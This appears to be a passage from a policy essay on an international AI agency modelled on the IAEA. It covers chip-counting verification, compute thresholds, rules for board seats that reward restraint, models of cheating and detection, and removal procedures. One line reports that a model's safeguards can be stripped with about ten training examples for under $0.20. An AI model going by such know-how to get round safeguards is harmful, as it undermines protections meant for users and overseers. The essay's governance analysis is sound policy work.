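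Governments became founding members by signing, regardless of their capability or record. Kazakhstan, long excluded from the IAEA's area groups, was among the first, and Iran, a critic of the IAEA's designated seats, joined within weeks. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

Members of the organisation would not necessarily sit on its governing body, however. Xinhua's account of the launch mentions no council or voting rule. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and is leading its ratification, so it is likely to have more influence than the other members whatever the formal rules are. WAICO concentrates on practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries. A body with those aims can offer open membership more easily than one that could order inspections in Shanghai or California.

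### Is the IAEA a good model for AI?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress the model's limits. Many of the objections concern inspections more than the board, but they still matter for the board because it can reward restraint only if inspectors can verify it.

One common objection is that companies, not governments, develop frontier AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, so a state with a seat on the IAEA Board could usually speak for its own programme. A government on an AI board might know less about its country's leading models than the firms that built them. Belfield replies that regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, all of which need scarce chips and enormous data centres. Governments could deny access to these to companies that break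 the rules.

This reply works only where a government is willing and able to control its companies. MIRI's agreement therefore requires each party to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from exceeding the training limits. By the same logic, a board that rewarded restraint should give a government's promise little weight until domestic law also bound the country's companies.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. The IAEA did not have its model agreement for NPT inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding, and frontier AI goes through several generations in that time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that worked under severe export restrictions and in January 2025 released a model that it claimed could rival leading systems at a fraction of the cost.

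But a board seats countries, and countries' rankings in AI are more stable than companies'. DeepSeek's success did not change which two countries led the field. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters and China about 15%. The speed of change in AI is a more serious problem for the technical limits that a board has to update. It is a good reason to let staff change those limits quickly, as both draft treaties do, and to avoid giving any one member a lasting veto.

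The hardest objection to answer is that AI models are difficult to count. Inspectors can weigh uranium and detect its radiation, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can duplicate it. Belfield and others would therefore count chips. Frontier training needs thousands of them, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. MIRI's agreement would require inspectors to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

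Counting chips has limits of its own. Hidden chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive, and smugglers already trade in them. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware. MIRI's draft would restrict research for this reason, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if progress stopped depending on large amounts of computing power.

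A count of chips also doesn't cover models that developers have already released. Gomes notes that people can run small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on ordinary hardware. Removing a model's safeguards can take as few as ten training examples and cost less than $0.20. An agency that counted chips could tell with some confidence which states could train a new frontier model, and perhaps which were choosing not to. It would have much more trouble confirming that a state had given up a dangerous model it already had, because the state could hand over the chips and keep a copy of the model.

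## Seat rules that could reward restraint in AI

An agency cannot reward restraint in AI until it has a definition that inspectors can apply. A workable definition would count a state as restrained if it could train a frontier model, legally limits the computing power that anyone under its jurisdiction may use for training, and lets inspectors confirm that nobody has exceeded the limit. This would exclude most countries, which cannot train such a model, and states that only promise restraint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it.

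A state can admit inspectors and follow the agency's safety rules while still training frontier models with the agency's permission. Its compliance is useful, but it has given up much less than a state that abstains from training them.

### A limit that inspectors can check

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, rather than the computing power that goes into them. But Belfield explains that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. A developer can, however, estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts.

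The published proposals put the limit in very different places, and this affects how easily a state could cheat. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would reach the proposed limits in the following times:

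| Limit on training | Where it comes from | Time for a hidden site to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | About 27 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Threshold for extra scrutiny in early AI regulation | 16 weeks |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Forethought's test of good standing | About three years |

A strict limit is much harder to verify than a loose one. A state could break the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP between two routine inspections, so MIRI's agreement would monitor even very small clusters of chips.

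Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching declared data centres, tracking new chips and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect an agency to manage the first two even under strict limits, because it can shut down a monitored site and because only a handful of companies make the chips. Undeclared chips are the weak point. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a determined agency could find more.

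Inspectors would also have to confirm what the chips had been used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the national regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report. Until such a method exists, a seat should depend mainly on what inspectors can observe, such as whether the number of chips matches the declared total and whether the country lets them into facilities on request. The limit should cover a country's companies abroad as well as its territory, because those companies could otherwise rent computing power elsewhere.

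A fixed limit also goes out of date. The computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest training run would be about a thousand times bigger in five years. If other countries kept building, a state that respected the original limit would fall further behind each year. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let that state train a more dangerous model without exceeding the limit. The agency would have to review the limit regularly, and an abstaining state would have to accept each revision to keep its seat.

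### What a "ten most advanced" rule would produce

The IAEA's rule would be easy to apply to the top two places in AI but very hard for the rest. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks where computing power has gone since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable models released in 2025, using Epoch AI's selection. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) projects the capacity of AI data centres from published building plans.

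| Measure | United States | China | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | All other countries share about 18% |
| Notable models in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | South Korea, 5 |
| AI data-centre capacity in 2030 (Xie and colleagues) | 73% | 5% | United Kingdom, 3% |

China's share in the projection may be lower partly because the projection relies on sites with public evidence. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate would be about a third of China's total. Liang (2026) reported in August, in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, that China had only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres.

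The gap between the United States and China looks far smaller if the agency measures model quality. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI. The two countries would take the first two seats under any of these measures, but the choice of measure would matter if their votes depended on their scores.

Below the leading countries, tiny differences would decide who got a seat. In the 2030 projection, the ten largest countries have 93% of capacity and the top three have 81%, so the other seven average less than 2% each. In the count of models, Canada, France and the United Kingdom follow South Korea with one each, as does Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI lists separately. The list covers only selected places, so other countries may have one too. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a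 single co-author could put a country in the top ten.

The states in the lower places would also change quickly. Xie and colleagues expect electricity use by AI data centres to grow 28-fold in the United Kingdom between 2024 and 2030, almost tenfold in India and eightfold in Malaysia. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters by May 2025. If an AI agency copied the IAEA's practice of designating the same states every year, its list would soon be outdated.

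### Which states have something to give up

To reward restraint, an agency mainly needs to know which states could exceed its limit. It could test whether a state has enough chips to exceed the limit within six months. At the rate used above, exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would take about 62,000 H100 chips, or 0.3% of the world's frontier AI chips. Several countries far behind the United States and China could plausibly meet this test, but most countries would not.

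Those countries could break the agency's limit without being able to match the leaders. Belfield thinks the largest training run in 2030 could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take tens of millions of chips. A middle-ranking power that stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP would be giving up the chance to train a dangerous model, though probably not the best one in the world.

It is also hard to say which chips belong to which country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between activities on a country's territory and those of companies headquartered there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production and operations in Switzerland account for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activities in Vietnam account for four. Neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activities proves that the government controls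 them.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. If one of them rents out a data centre in Malaysia and never trains a frontier model there, Malaysia has not necessarily shown restraint. The agency could count the chips on a state's territory, because the government can admit inspectors and cut the power, but give credit only where that government has passed a law limiting the chips' use.

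### Four rules, six invented states and three seats

The rules under discussion give seats on different grounds:

- The capability rule gives seats to the states with the most computing power.
- The compliance rule uses the same ranking but leaves out states that refuse inspectors or break the agency's rules.
- The abstainer rule reserves seats for states that could exceed the limit on training and verifiably do not.
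- The verification rule gives seats to the states that contribute most inspectors, equipment and money to checking, much as the test-ban treaty would for part of its council.

The figures for the six states below are invented for illustration. A state needs at least 10 units of computing power to exceed the limit. Compliant states may train larger models with the agency's permission.

| Invented state | Computing power | Trains models above the limit | Obeys the rules and admits inspectors | Contribution to verification |
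|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 100 | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Borea | 60 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Corvia | 25 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Delmar | 15 | No | Yes | 4 |
| Estra | 12 | No | Yes | 8 |
| Farland | 1 | No | Yes | 9 |

With three seats to fill, the rules produce four different boards:

| Rule | Who gets the seats |
|---|---|
| Capability | Arden, Borea, Corvia |
| Compliance | Arden, Corvia, Delmar |
| Abstainer | Delmar, Estra, one seat empty |
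| Verification | Farland, Estra, Arden |

Delmar has a seat under two of the rules, but only the abstainer rule rewards it for holding back. To see this, suppose that one state changes its behaviour and the others do not:

| Change | Capability | Compliance | Abstainer | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delmar starts training large models with permission | Still no seat | Keeps its seat | Loses its seat | Still no seat |
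| Corvia stops training large models | Keeps its seat | Keeps its seat | Gains a seat | Still no seat |
| Borea admits inspectors and obeys the rules | Keeps its seat | Gains a seat | Still no seat | Still no seat |

The capability rule does not affect any of these decisions, at least if the agency counts chips. If the agency counted models, Corvia could lose its seat by stopping, and the rule would penalise restraint.

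The compliance rule gives Borea a reason to let inspectors in. That may be worth more to the agency than anything Delmar could do, because Borea has four times Delmar's computing power and nobody is supervising it. But Borea would take Delmar's seat, so a state that abstained would lose its place to a stronger one that accepted inspections but kept building. The agency could avoid this by adding a seat.

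Under the abstainer rule, the board would exclude Arden, Borea and Corvia, which together have 87% of the computing power in the example. Those states would have little reason to obey the board. The verification rule gives seats to Farland, which cannot build frontier models, and Arden, which is building them. This rule rewards a useful service and gives poor countries a better chance of a seat than the other rules do, but it doesn't reward restraint.

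An agency could combine the rules by reserving some seats for compliant states with the most computing power and others for states that could build frontier AI but don't, and filling the rest by election. The states with the most computing power would then have a stake in the agency, and some seats would still depend on restraint.

### When would a seat change a government's decision?

Under the abstainer rule, a state gets a seat if it holds back and has no claim to that seat if it builds. Using the terms introduced earlier, p is 1 and q is 0, so the seat matters only if its value V exceeds C, the net cost of holding back. For AI, that cost is F, the value to the government of having frontier AI after development costs and risks, minus B, the other benefits it would lose by building. The state therefore prefers abstaining to building openly if

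V + B > F

A government could also accept the seat and build in secret. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch it in time to stop the project. If they catch it, suppose it ends up with neither the benefits nor the AI. If they don't, it has both. Cheating is then worth (1 − d) × (V + B + F) on average, and honest restraint is worth V + B. Honesty is the better choice if

V + B > F × (1 − d) / d

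A government holds back only if both conditions hold. If inspectors catch more than half of secret projects, the temptation to build openly is the harder one to overcome. Below half, it is the temptation to cheat. The numbers here are invented:

| Situation | Value of frontier AI (F) | Seat (V) | Other benefits (B) | Chance of detection (d) | V + B must exceed | Does the state hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
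| Seat alone | 100 | 5 | 0 | 80% | 100 | No |
| Other benefits alone | 100 | 0 | 97 | 80% | 100 | No |
| Seat and other benefits | 100 | 5 | 97 | 80% | 100 | Yes |
| The same with weak inspections | 100 | 5 | 97 | 40% | 150 | No |
| State with little interest in frontier AI | 4 | 5 | 0 | 80% | 4 | Yes |

A seat worth 5 changes a government's decision only when the other benefits fall between 95 and 100, or when the government was hardly tempted in the first place. Most of the reward therefore has to come from other benefits. Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining, and Forethought proposes profits and trade. Weak inspections can remove the incentive. If the chance of detection falls from 80% to 40%, the agency would need another 48 units of benefits, almost ten times the value of the seat, to restore it.

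The United States and China would each benefit most from the other's restraint. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers in which both gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs. In the model, an agreement can last only while each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it would have to spend on monitoring to deter cheating. Even then, both countries could still end up racing.

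His model also shows why a bargain that works at first may fail later. In his main scenario, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret project started two years later would need only 5.74 months. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding the project each month (an invented figure), their chance of finding it before it caught up would drop from 72% to 45%. The state in the table with a seat and other benefits stays honest only if the chance of being caught is at least about 50%, so it would start to cheat even though its reward was no smaller.

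Gan calculates that cooperation could last 18.9 months in this scenario. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. His inputs are illustrative, so the exact durations matter less than the trend. Even the longer period is well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. An agency would probably have to increase its inspections every year or limit the number of chips as well as their use.

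These calculations treat cheating as a single gamble. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) instead models cooperation as a game that countries play repeatedly, in which the only punishment for getting caught is that cooperation ends. The prospect of losing many years of benefits helps keep a patient government honest. This is a reason to let abstainers keep their seats for as long as they abstain, since a government with a single two-year term would have little to lose near the end of it.

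### What if states build up in order to qualify?

An abstainer seat might tempt a government to buy chips just to be rewarded for not training a frontier model with them. The NPT dealt with a related problem by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. No later test could earn a country that status. China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in 1964, but India's test in 1974 came too late.

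An AI agreement could likewise reserve abstainer seats for states that already had enough chips on a date before the negotiations began, because announcing a future date would start a rush to buy chips. Negotiators could also list the existing data centres by name in an annex. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 similarly named the warships its parties agreed to scrap.

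A baseline date has drawbacks. The NPT's date gave lasting recognition to the countries that built bombs first, and it did not stop India or Pakistan from building theirs. In AI, the list of capable states would soon be out of date, and a country that became capable in 2030 would have nothing to gain from restraint. The agency could admit latecomers after a long waiting period, such as ten years of clean inspections. A government that wanted a quick seat would then gain little by stockpiling chips.

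The danger is also smaller than it was with nuclear technology. At 2025 prices, the 62,000 chips in the earlier test would cost about $2 billion, while the Security Council studies suggest that a temporary seat on the Council brings about $16 million a year in extra American aid. Hardly any government would buy the chips just to get a seat. A few that already wanted a data centre might build a larger one, but data centres have many harmless uses, unlike a reprocessing plant with no reactors to serve.

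### What if the leading powers refuse to be outvoted?

If states that abstain from building frontier AI held many board seats, they could impose rules on the states that are building it, and those states might stay out of the agency to avoid this. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning a race could plausibly do better under a treaty, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. A state that is behind could also offer the leader concessions to join, and protection against being outvoted would be a valuable one.

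One form of protection is a double majority, in which a proposal must win two counts. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, tightening controls on chemicals it already covers requires two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. When the council of the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, holds a formal vote, a proposal needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that provide 60% of the money.

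Weighting votes by computing power instead of money would be a mistake. The United States, with 72% of computing power, could block everything by itself, while China, with about 10%, could block nothing without help, so China would have no reason to accept the rule. Requiring a minimum number of votes from certain groups of states works better. For example, a board could have five seats for powerful compliant states, five for abstainers and five elected ones, and a decision could require eight of the 15 votes, including at least three from the powerful states and three from the abstainers. The United States and China would then need one other powerful state to block a proposal, and any three abstainers could also block one.

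A simple blocking minority is easier to negotiate but protects the abstainers less. If the same board needed ten votes to act, any six members could stop it. The five powerful states would need only one more vote to block a decision, and could seek it from elected members that depended on them for chips or aid.

Washington and Beijing might still insist on individual vetoes. The agency could let each veto new obligations on itself, as long as neither could veto an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model. When one member requests a challenge inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it within 12 hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no member has ever requested one. This suggests that an AI agency should also let its own inspectors start an investigation, instead of waiting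 for one government to accuse another.

### Would a reserved seat be a consolation prize?

States that abstained from building frontier AI might get seats that carried prestige but little influence, while the powerful states made the important decisions. Governments notice the difference, as Italy did when it turned down a permanent place on an advisory committee. If a reserved seat came with a weaker vote, it would also show states that building frontier AI was the way to get a stronger one.

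Abstainers should therefore have full votes, the same right as other members to chair the board, and access to the same inspection reports. A country that has given up frontier AI has a particular need to know quickly if a rival is breaking the rules, because it would need time to respond. Early warning may be worth more to such a government than the status of a seat, especially if it has no large intelligence service.

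Equal votes cannot stop powerful states from making decisions outside an AI agency. The leading nuclear states did most of their nuclear business outside the IAEA, and AI powers could reach their own agreements about chips and models before the board met. A vote would then be a poor reward for restraint, because the board would have little left to decide. The agency can limit this by giving the board control over things that matter to states that show restraint, such as who receives chips or a share of the profits.

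### How could the agency remove a member fairly?

A seat can reward restraint only if a state can lose it, but a majority could use the power of removal against a government it disliked for other reasons. South Africa's removal from the IAEA Board, on the pretext of a finding about technology, shows how easily this can happen when a rule has no test of conduct. The agreement should list the actions for which a state would lose its seat, which might include exceeding the limit on training, hiding a large cluster of chips, or refusing inspectors entry for more than a set number of days.

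The IAEA's Statute contains a good example of a factual trigger. Under Article XIX, a member that owes at least two years' contributions has no vote, unless the General Conference decides the reasons were beyond the member's control. Nobody has to judge the member's character, and the member regains its vote when it pays.

Evidence about AI will rarely be as clear as an unpaid bill, so the inspectorate should make the finding and a panel of independent experts should review it before the member loses its seat. If ten abstainers each had a 2% chance of being falsely accused in any year, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of them was, which is high enough to justify a review. During the review, the state could keep its seat but not vote on its own case. If the panel confirmed the finding, suspension would follow automatically unless three-quarters of the other members voted against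 it, so a few allies could not block it.

The rules should also let a state regain a seat it has lost. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members suspend a state's rights until it takes the steps needed to comply. An AI agency could restore a seat once inspectors confirmed that the state had shut down the forbidden project, declared all its chips and passed inspections for a fixed period, perhaps two years. Until then, another state should fill the seat on the condition that it leaves when the original member returns. Otherwise the replacement would have a reason to keep the original member out.

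Such rules would not cover a member that invaded its neighbour but respected every limit on AI. Some governments would find that intolerable, as the European Union does with Russia's seat at the IAEA. They could add a separate procedure for grave breaches of the UN Charter, with a higher majority and its own process for regaining a seat. Keeping it separate would assure a government considering restraint that it could not lose the seat it had earned because of a quarrel over trade or human rights.
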